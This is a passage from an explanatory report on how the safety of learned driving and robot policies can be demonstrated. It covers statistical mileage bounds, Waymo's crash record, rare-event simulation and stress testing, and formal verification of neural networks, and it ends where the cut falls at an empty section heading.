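In their example, $r$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and $g$ is one hundredth of that. With $c = 0.9$, the logarithm is 0.75 and the car needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With $c = 0.1$, it needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when the engineers are just under 50% sure that the car meets their goal.

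At $c = 0.95$ the formula requires no driving at all, which shows how heavily the result depends on the prior. Being 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief, and testing it directly would take about 27 billion clean miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support for it could come from giving the car separate safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, like the radar check in the previous section, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The starting value would be the share of similar, similarly verified systems that later proved free of safety faults, reduced somewhat to be cautious. Failure-free simulation could then raise it. They leave open how to support a prior strong enough for the safety levels that people want from driverless cars.

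A death during testing raises the required mileage more under this method than under the classical one. Zhao and colleagues assume that even a perfect driving system would cause one death in $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail. A death would be almost impossible in a car that good, so under the worst-case prior it shifts nearly all the probability to the car being bad. For the human rate and $c = 0.9$, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation.

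The formula still assumes that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another.

### What a retrained network inherits

Suppose version A of the delivery car's policy has a long clean record, and the developers retrain it into version B. Discarding the whole record seems wasteful, but applying all of it to B assumes that retraining never makes a policy worse. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case. The assessor states how sure they are that B is no worse than A, and the calculation again uses the worst prior consistent with what the assessor has stated.

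Take the earlier example, in which A has driven its 69 million clean miles, and the human rate is again the limit for B:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles that B still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Oddly, the last figure shows B needing more driving than A did from scratch, because the engineers' 90% belief was about A. They believe only that B is probably no worse than A, and a 20% doubt about that is too large for a 95% claim. An assessor with independent grounds for trusting B's design could state them and need less driving.

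For a neural network, 99% is a demanding requirement, because the training method does not guarantee that a policy that gets better at handling cyclists won't get worse at handling kerbs. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated testing in simulation and libraries of regression tests, which check each new version against past problem cases. They also suggest restricting the training process so that developers can argue that each update is an improvement, but no such argument exists yet.

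Developers sometimes point instead to a falling rate of disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the software. These are much more common than crashes, so a trend shows up quickly. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to base a safety claim on it. First, the rate depends on the driver as well as the car. A driver who has come to trust the car may intervene less often and miss more real dangers, so the rate can fall while the risk rises. Second, a downward trend over many updates doesn't show that the latest update continued it, because even a disastrous update would match the forecast until its first failure.

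### The largest record so far

Waymo has by far the most evidence of this kind. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page compares crashes that the company must report to the federal safety regulator with crashes of human drivers in the same places:

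| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002–0.032 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |

The intervals are based on crash counts of about 3, 183 and 80, inferred from the published reductions. They use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does, and account for uncertainty only in Waymo's own crash rate. For serious injuries, the interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

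The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, and it covers only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. The benchmark injury rate varies greatly by location (6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix), so Waymo's analysts also weight each part of a city by how much the company's cars drive there. They can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are yearly averages.

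The analysts raise the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The other two benchmarks aren't corrected for unreported crashes, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest vehicles. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap. There is no comparable figure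 for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo produced most of these analyses itself, but several checks support the results. The company publishes the underlying data, and its methods have been peer reviewed in two journal papers. The first, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), covered 7.14 million miles. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both papers and also compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. That method cannot give a crash rate, but its results match the 2025 paper's finding that intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

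In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%.

The record covers Waymo's whole operation, including staff who advise the cars remotely, and doesn't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', but its competitor Cruise's was much higher.

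Waymo's record also pools the miles of every software release. Waymo argues that splitting them would leave too few for each release, and that researchers pool data in the same way for older safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the company's cars have reduced injuries, but miles driven by earlier releases don't establish that the current one is safe. Waymo relies on its pre-release approval process for that. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

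The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's record had no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that the zero-failure bound requires.

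The serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, so its rate sets a ceiling on the rate of fatal crashes. With about three crashes in the category, the upper end of the interval is 3.2 crashes per 100 million miles, roughly three times the national rate of *deaths*. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes seems likely to kill fewer people too, since the most common causes of serious and fatal crashes overlap. But this assumes that the policy has no rare type of failure that kills more often than human crashes do, and the miles driven so far are too few to test that.

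### Robots tested twenty times

Most makers of learned robot policies have far less evidence. A laboratory might train a robot arm by imitation to put cups in a rack, run it 20 times and report 18 successes. The usual approximate formula gives a failure rate of 10% plus or minus 13%, which includes negative rates. An exact binomial interval avoids this by using the probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which two or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 2 failures in 20 runs, the interval is 1.2% to 31.7%.

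With no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$:

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Suppose a new policy fails in 2 of 20 trials and the old one failed in 6 of 20. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the new policy about 12% of the time.

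Because each trial takes someone's time, experimenters like to stop as soon as the result looks clear. If they then compute an ordinary confidence interval, they make the same error as someone who extends a road test after a death. A sequential test accounts for early stopping by setting the stopping rule in advance. Suppose testers want to tell a 1% failure rate from a 10% one, with about a 5% chance of error either way. After each trial, they calculate how probable the results so far would be under each rate, and they stop when one probability is at least 19 times the other. A policy that never fails passes after 31 trials. After one failure, it needs about 24 more successes to pass, and if a second failure comes within the first 19 trials, the policy fails the test.

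These figures apply only to conditions like those of the trials. If the experimenter used one table, one lamp and four cups, 299 successes show nothing about a different kitchen. To make a claim about new kitchens, the experimenter has to sample kitchens at random from those where the robot will work. The sample size is then the number of kitchens, so 300 trials in one kitchen count as a sample of one.

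Kitchens are expensive, so developers would like to use the same ones for training and for the guarantee. Normally they can't, because the policy may have fitted itself to those particular rooms. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues have applied to robot control, put a price on that fitting. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the $N$ training environments, the developers choose a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies. Training turns it into another distribution, $P$, and the robot draws its policy from $P$. If the robot never fails in the training environments, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over which environments the developers happened to sample, its average failure rate in new ones is at most

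$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{N}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training moved the distribution. If the developers start with 150 equally likely policies and training picks one, KL is $\ln 150$, or about 5. With 1,000 environments and 95% confidence, the bound is then about 1.2%. If a finished policy were tested without failure in 1,000 fresh environments, the bound would be 0.3%. Reusing the training environments therefore makes the bound four times as large, but avoids collecting a second set.

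For a large neural network, training can move the distribution much further. If KL were 500, the same 1,000 environments would guarantee only that the failure rate is below about 40% (from a slightly tighter form of the bound). Developers can keep the KL term small by training first in other environments, such as simulated ones, and using the resulting distribution as $P_0$. However small the KL term is, the bound shrinks no faster than $1/N$, so showing a failure rate of one in a million still takes millions of environments.

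## Can simulation measure failures too rare to observe in operation?

A fleet cannot drive enough miles to show that deaths are rare, but a simulator can run thousands of trips at once without endangering anyone. The simulator tracks every vehicle and pedestrian, computes what the car's sensors would detect, passes that to the policy, and moves the car according to the policy's action. It repeats this every tenth of a second of simulated time, so the test is closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

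The simplest test, Monte Carlo sampling, draws trips at random in the proportions in which they occur on real streets and counts the collisions. If a trip ends in a collision with probability $p$, the estimate from $n$ trips is the number of collisions divided by $n$. Its typical error, as a share of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of collisions, reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 collisions. If one trip in a million ends in a collision, testers need about 100 million trips. To be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10% of the true rate, they need nearly four times as many trips.

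*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 simulated runs of a driverless truck took about 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years. At the paper's price of $1.20 an hour for a cloud computer, they would cost about $1.6 million. A large company could pay that once, but it would have to pay again after each retraining, and measuring a failure rate of one in a billion would cost a thousand times more.

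### Drawing the hard cases more often

Most simulated trips are uneventful and reveal little about collisions. Importance sampling makes the hard trips more common and then corrects for having done so. Let $x$ be everything that the simulator draws at random in a trip, such as the weather and each pedestrian's movements. Let $P(x)$ be the real probability of $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the trip ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The testers choose another distribution, $q$, that favours hard trips. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the sum unchanged:

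$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over trips drawn from $q$, in which each collision counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ of a collision.

Suppose a child runs out in front of the delivery car on one trip in 10,000, the car hits the child in 1% of those cases, and it never hits anyone otherwise. The collision rate is then one in a million, so it would take 100 million ordinary trips to produce about 100 collisions. If the testers make a child run out on every simulated trip, 10,000 trips produce about as many. Each collision has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-4} / 10^4 = 10^{-6}$, again with an error of about 10%.

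The ideal $q$ would contain only trips that end in collisions, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal $p$, and a single run would give the exact answer. But building that $q$ requires knowing every failure and its probability, which is what the testers are trying to learn. They have to guess where the failures are, and wrong guesses cause the method's characteristic error.

Suppose the car also fails when low sun reflects off a wet road at a crossing. This happens on two trips in a million and always causes a collision, so the true rate is three in a million. A sampler that never draws low sun still gives an estimate of one in a million, plus or minus 10%. The testers calculate that 10% only from the trips they drew, so it doesn't account for the missing ones. Running more simulations only narrows the range around the wrong number.

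To avoid this, $q(x)$ must be above zero wherever a collision is possible, but meeting that mathematical condition is not enough in practice. Suppose the sampler draws the low-sun trip once in 100,000 runs on average. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't appear in 10,000 runs, and the estimate is then a third of the true rate. If it appears once, its weight of 0.2 raises the estimate to 21 in a million, seven times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is misleading. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the same formula to rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

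One precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents wild jumps in the estimate. This helps less with failures that nobody suspected, because only the runs from the real distribution are sure to produce them at their real rate. With 100,000 runs, 10,000 of them from the real distribution, an unsuspected failure that occurs on 3 trips in 10,000 could still have a 5% chance of never appearing.

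Subset simulation doesn't require testers to guess where the failures are, but it needs a score for how close each trip came to a collision. Suppose the car comes within 4 metres of someone on a tenth of trips, within 2 metres on a tenth of those, and so on. After six stages, the probability is one in a million, and each stage needs only a few thousand runs, made by slightly altering the closest trips from the stage before. Subset simulation can still miss a failure if the trips that would lead to it look ordinary early on, because the first selection drops them. In the industry review *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners reported that they already use similar techniques, and named the large number of variables in a traffic scene as a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method that adapts several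 sampling distributions at once to cover separate failure regions. This method gives accurate results in numerical examples for probabilities down to one in 100,000.

### Learning where the failures are

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied policies whose runs either pass or fail, so subset simulation has no score to guide it. Policies fail often early in training, so the researchers trained a second network on those failures to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then used its predictions to choose tests for the finished policy.

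They tried this on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Each figure for finding a first failure is the median over five policies. The estimation figures are the numbers of runs needed to be 95% sure of coming within a factor of three of the true rate:

| Task | Random runs | Runs with the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
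| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The gain is far smaller for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Uesato and colleagues took the stable estimates as evidence that their sampler covered all the failures. They had a better reason to trust it because they had measured the true rates with 5 million and 20 million random runs. That check won't be available for a policy whose failures are too rare to count. They also acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished policy's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors. This may well happen, since training can remove the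 common early failures and leave unusual ones.

Traffic adds a further difficulty, because a trip contains many random choices and its weight is the product of one ratio for each. If a tester doubled the probability of the chosen action at each of 600 steps, the weight would be $2^{-600}$, and the estimate would depend on a few unusual trips. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by changing very few choices. The surrounding vehicles drive as humans do in recordings. A trained network sets the probability that the most dangerous neighbour makes a hostile manoeuvre, but only at critical moments, when a crash could soon follow. Training used only these moments and discarded more than 99% of the time steps.

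On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary 400-metre runs, and in 3 of every 1,000 runs among the trained vehicles. Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 runs with the trained vehicles, instead of 190 million ordinary runs, to estimate the crash rate in ordinary runs to within 30%. That is about 2,100 times fewer runs. For full 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was 940 times.

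The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Their crash-rate estimates settled after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million runs. This reduction is the study's most striking result but also its least checked, because nobody can drive 20 million laps for comparison. In simulation, the researchers could compare their estimate with 234 million ordinary episodes. That comparison showed that an alternative training scheme underestimated the crash rate even as it produced more and more crashes.

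### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers often want to find a failure so that they can repair it, and don't need its rate. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause one. In the version that Warner and colleagues used, each time step goes as follows:

1. The second agent chooses a disturbance, such as an error of half a metre in where the truck perceives the car ahead.
2. The simulator adds the disturbance to the truck's observation, and the truck's software acts on it.
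3. The simulator returns the new state, whether a collision has occurred, and how probable the disturbance was under a model of sensor noise.
4. The second agent receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward. If the run ends without a collision, it also receives a large penalty, which grows with the closest distance between the vehicles.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent with the highest reward has found the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a collision. The distance term helps early in training, when no run has yet ended in a collision and the agent would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

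Aviation engineers used the method first. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of aircraft on a collision course. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the ACAS X team. In a second search, they looked for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than the existing system, TCAS. The results contributed to the certification case, and the standards body RTCA accepted the new system.

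Warner and colleagues, three of whom work for the truck developer Torc Robotics, applied the method to a commercial driving system. In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. None of the 2,000 ordinary runs ended in a collision, but 94.6% of 300 runs did when the trained agent chose the noise. A second method, which trains a network like those used to generate images to produce many different noise patterns, caused collisions in 9 of 300 runs. Its collisions were far more probable under the noise model and more varied, whereas the trained agent tended to repeat one pattern. In four of the nine, the truck could not have avoided the collision by the end because it could not brake hard enough to stop in time. The researchers attribute the other five to the planning software.

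The 94.6% measures how good the second agent is at causing collisions, not how often the truck would have one. The evidence for how often is the 2,000 clean runs, which show only that collisions happen in fewer than about 0.15% of such cut-ins under the assumed noise. Counting the failures a search finds doesn't show how often a policy fails either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 failure scenarios of which 4 were distinct and the rest differed only in objects that didn't affect the car's decisions. If a search finds no failures, the policy may be safe or the agent may have searched the wrong scenarios.

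Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combine a search with a statistical bound. They train a policy, record 1,000 runs, and use another network to compress each state into a short list of numbers. Among those compressed states they draw a strict boundary around the region that looks safe, and a looser boundary outside it. States between the two are the doubtful ones, so the policy trains further from starting points that are likely to lead there. They then compute new lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks the safety rule. Their test problems were a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and a cart that balances a pole (CartPole):

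| Problem | After first training | After more ordinary training | After training on generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |

The generated scenarios clearly help, and the upper bounds are lower than those of every other training method in the comparison. But an upper bound of 15% is still far above one in a million. Even with no violations, the upper bound in the formula shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, so this method would still need millions of them. It also assumes that runs in training are representative of runs in use.

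### Where the simulator differs from the street

All of these methods estimate how often the policy fails *in the simulator*. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with ordinary runs of the same simulation. They argue that those runs can represent real safety because recorded human driving determines how the simulated vehicles behave. But the simulation makes simplifications, such as having every lane change take one second, and the study covers other vehicles and road shape but not weather.

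Other road users are hard to simulate because they react. If the simulator simply replays a recording and the delivery car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the van behind keeps to its old path and drives into it. Developers can instead model how people respond, but the model's errors matter most in rare situations, which have the fewest recordings. Suppose developers fit a bell curve to how abruptly pedestrians step out. A bell curve puts about 3 pedestrians in 10 million more than five standard deviations above the average. Another common curve with the same average and standard deviation (Student's $t$ with five degrees of freedom) puts about 7 in 10,000 there, over 2,000 times as many. A few dozen recordings often can't show which curve is right, and importance sampling concentrates the test on this far end of the curve.

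Sensor errors raise the same problem. Warner and colleagues assumed their truck's sensor noise rather than measuring it. They used a bell curve that widens with distance and treated it as a requirement, arguing that a sensor that meets it should do at least as well as the simulated one. This is a sensible way to avoid modelling every sensor, but their calculation treats the error at each time step as independent of the last. Under that assumption, the chance that twenty errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in the same direction is about one in $10^{16}$, whereas a slightly misaligned sensor would produce such a run every day.

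For a policy that works directly from camera images, differences between simulated and real images may make the test results misleading. The network may respond to a texture that real images lack, or the graphics software may leave out glare that would affect the network in real images. Feng and colleagues tested a real car among virtual vehicles, which removes errors in modelling the car's brakes and steering. It doesn't test whether the car's sensors can detect another vehicle, because the other vehicles are virtual.

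Developers have to show that a simulator is credible before relying on it, and the UN's rules also require this. They usually drive a set of scenarios on a track, recreate them in the simulator, and compare the distance at which the car first detects a pedestrian, the moment it brakes, the final gap between car and pedestrian, and whether the car passes the test. The scenarios should be ones that developers did not use to tune the simulator. Developers can also compare the traffic as a whole, for example by checking whether simulated drivers cut in as often and as closely as recorded ones.

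Most published studies of accelerated testing do not check their estimates against real-world outcomes. Uesato and colleagues and Feng and colleagues validated theirs against longer runs of the same simulator. Feng and colleagues compared crash types, impact speeds and near misses as well as crash rates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises works that report failure rates without any indication that the results reflect real-world outcomes.

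Repeating simulated failures on a track is useful, but it can reveal only false alarms. The dangerous mistake is a trip that passes in the simulator but would end in a collision on the street. If the simulator showed one collision per million trips but missed one per 100,000, the missed collisions would outnumber the simulated ones ten to one. By the $3/r$ rule of the previous section, showing that missed collisions happen on fewer than one trip in a million would take about 3 million real trips without a collision, and the developers turned to simulation because they couldn't drive that far.

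An error in how *often* something happens is easier to correct. If new recordings show that children run out twice as often as the testers assumed, the testers can double $P(x)$ for those trips and recompute the estimate without rerunning any simulations. Comparisons between two systems, as in the study of ACAS X and TCAS, are also more reliable than absolute rates, because an error in the simulated encounters affects both systems and partly cancels out. The error cancels less when the two systems are networks that react differently to artificial images.

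### Situations nobody modelled

A simulator can produce only the objects and behaviours that someone has put in, but it can combine them in new ways, and many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should move off once the pedestrian has crossed, but should wait for the worker to turn the sign. A simulator that contains people, poles and signs can produce both scenes, but someone must specify the correct response to each.

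Records of real driving do allow an estimate of how often such novelties will occur. Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 hard situations and sorted them by type, and 120 of them belong to a type that appears only once. Remove one record at random and ask whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It is missing exactly when the removed record was one of the 120, so the chance is 1.2%. The next situation on the street stands in nearly the same relation to the existing records, so the probability that it is of a new type is also about 1.2%. I. J. Good and Alan Turing discovered this estimate, which needs no assumption about how many types exist:

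$$\Pr(\text{next type is new}) \approx \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of records}}.$$

If the policy handles 99% of new types safely, it still fails in $0.012 \times 0.01$, or 120 in a million, of all hard situations. A simulated failure rate of one in a million for the known types adds little to that. The 99% is only a guess, however, because the formula doesn't measure how dangerous a new type will be. The answer also depends on how situations are sorted into types. An engineer who counts rain capes and umbrellas as one type will find fewer types seen only once than an engineer who separates them. The estimate also applies only where driving continues as before, so records from forty streets are a poor guide to a new street.

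The policy also has little experience with a type of condition that appears only twice in the records. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to all conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

Testers who stop once the Good–Turing figure looks low enough make the early-stopping error described in the previous section. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the probability of new kinds of failure, and the bound remains valid no matter when testing stops. The method works like a wager that this probability is below some level $u$. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by slightly more than 1, and each new kind cuts it sharply. If the true probability were $u$ or more, the gambler could not expect to profit, so a twentyfold gain is good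 evidence that the probability is below $u$. In the simplest version, with everything staked on a level of 1%, a twentyfold gain takes 302 runs without a new kind of failure. The full method takes longer, because the probability falls as testers discover failures and the wager has to restart repeatedly to keep up. Li and colleagues have tested the method on records of AI programs that write software, where it gave tighter bounds than standard corrections, but not on vehicles.

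They also note that no useful bound can be fixed before seeing the data, because there may always be so many rare kinds of failure that nearly all remain unseen. Koopman (2018) had made the practical version of this argument for cars with two invented cases. In both, a dangerous surprise occurs once in a million miles and the developers test for a billion miles:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
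|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen during the test | nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | very many | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing estimate that the next surprise is new | about 0% | about 99% |

The last row follows from Koopman's numbers but is not his own. In the second case, the test produces about 1,000 surprises, and about 990 of them are of a kind seen only once. Developers who record how often each kind of surprise occurs can therefore tell which case they are closer to, even though the overall surprise rate is the same in both.

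Koopman believes that real streets resemble the second case, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. He concludes that fixing failures as they occur on the road will not by itself make the cars safe enough. He adds that a fix may not work even for a known surprise, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. His numbers are hypothetical, and he treats each kind of surprise as separate. A network that learns to recognise a rain cape may also get better at recognising umbrellas, so one fix could remove several kinds of surprise.

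A heavy tail limits how much developers can improve a car by fixing the problems they have seen, but it doesn't imply that the current rate of harm is high. In both of Koopman's cases, the car starts with one surprise per million miles, and whether that is tolerable depends on how many surprises injure someone. Real driving can show this in a way that simulation can't, because it includes situations nobody thought to model. The injury rate of Waymo's cars, for example, includes any injuries from unforeseen situations they met in 271 million miles.

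## Can a neural controller be proved safe?

A test on the street or in a simulator can miss a failure because nobody tried the input that causes it. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs so unlikely that no sampler would draw them. The simplest proofs concern the network by itself. An engineer chooses a region of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and a program called a verifier tries to show that the network $f$ satisfies

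$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

If the delivery car's policy took in distances and speeds instead of camera images, $X$ could be every state in which a stopped van is less than 10 metres ahead, and $Y$ could be every command that brakes.

### A proof about two neurons

Verifiers work best on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with two of them,

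$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and suppose that $y$ must not exceed 1.5. The output is just $x$ without its sign, so it never exceeds 1. The cheapest method of proof, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Both neurons range from 0 to 1, which gives their sum a range of 0 to 2, and the proof fails. The bound is too loose because one neuron reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the other only at $x = -1$, and interval bounds lose that connection.

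Splitting the region at zero completes the proof. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. For $x$ from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and $y$ has the same range. The two halves cover every input, so $y$ always stays below 1.5.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds for a region and sets the region aside if the bounds lie inside $Y$. Otherwise, it searches for an input that breaks the property, and a single such input disproves the property. If it finds neither a proof nor a violation, it splits the region, either by cutting the range of an input, as above, or by fixing one neuron as on or off, and treats each part in the same way. Once it has fixed every neuron, the network is a linear function whose exact bounds are easy to compute. The procedure therefore always finishes, but 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns,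 or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These linear bounds add up to 1, so they prove the limit of 1.5 without any split. Larger networks usually need both tighter bounds and splitting.

No known method avoids the explosion of cases on every network, because the question "does any input break the property?" is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input quickly checks whether it breaks the property, but finding such an input is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause becomes the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$, which outputs 1 if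 the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one neuron per clause gives the number of false clauses. To rule out values between 0 and 1, two more neurons per variable add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether this total can reach zero would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

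In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 100 networks built on this principle. The organisers know the right answer for each, so they can use the networks to catch faulty verifiers. Trained networks may be much easier to verify than the worst case, and the competition measures how much easier.

### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

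The classic case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. ACAS X looks up its advice in a very large table, and engineers trained neural networks to replace it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network needs about a thousandth of the table's storage and does about as well in simulation. The ACAS Xu prototype had 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft.

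In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that proved several properties of these networks. One was that the system always issues an alert when another aircraft is directly ahead. The full set has ten properties, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, three verifiers each completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

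Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. That is impressive progress in nine years, but the size of the region matters as much as the size of the network:

| Problem | Weights | Varying inputs | Region | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
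| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Wide ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | Parts of the state space | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to one photo | 160 of 200 |

The last row concerns proofs that a label stays the same when every pixel of one photograph becomes slightly lighter or darker. The competition includes a network with 138 million weights, but only for changes to single images. A driving policy would need a proof that covers both a large network and a large region.

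Proofs about small input changes can also be slow. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN could spend up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about them, and it left about 5% unresolved. One classifier labelled 84% of its test photos correctly, but only 66% of the photos had a proof that the correct label survives any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

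### When errors in the proof accumulate

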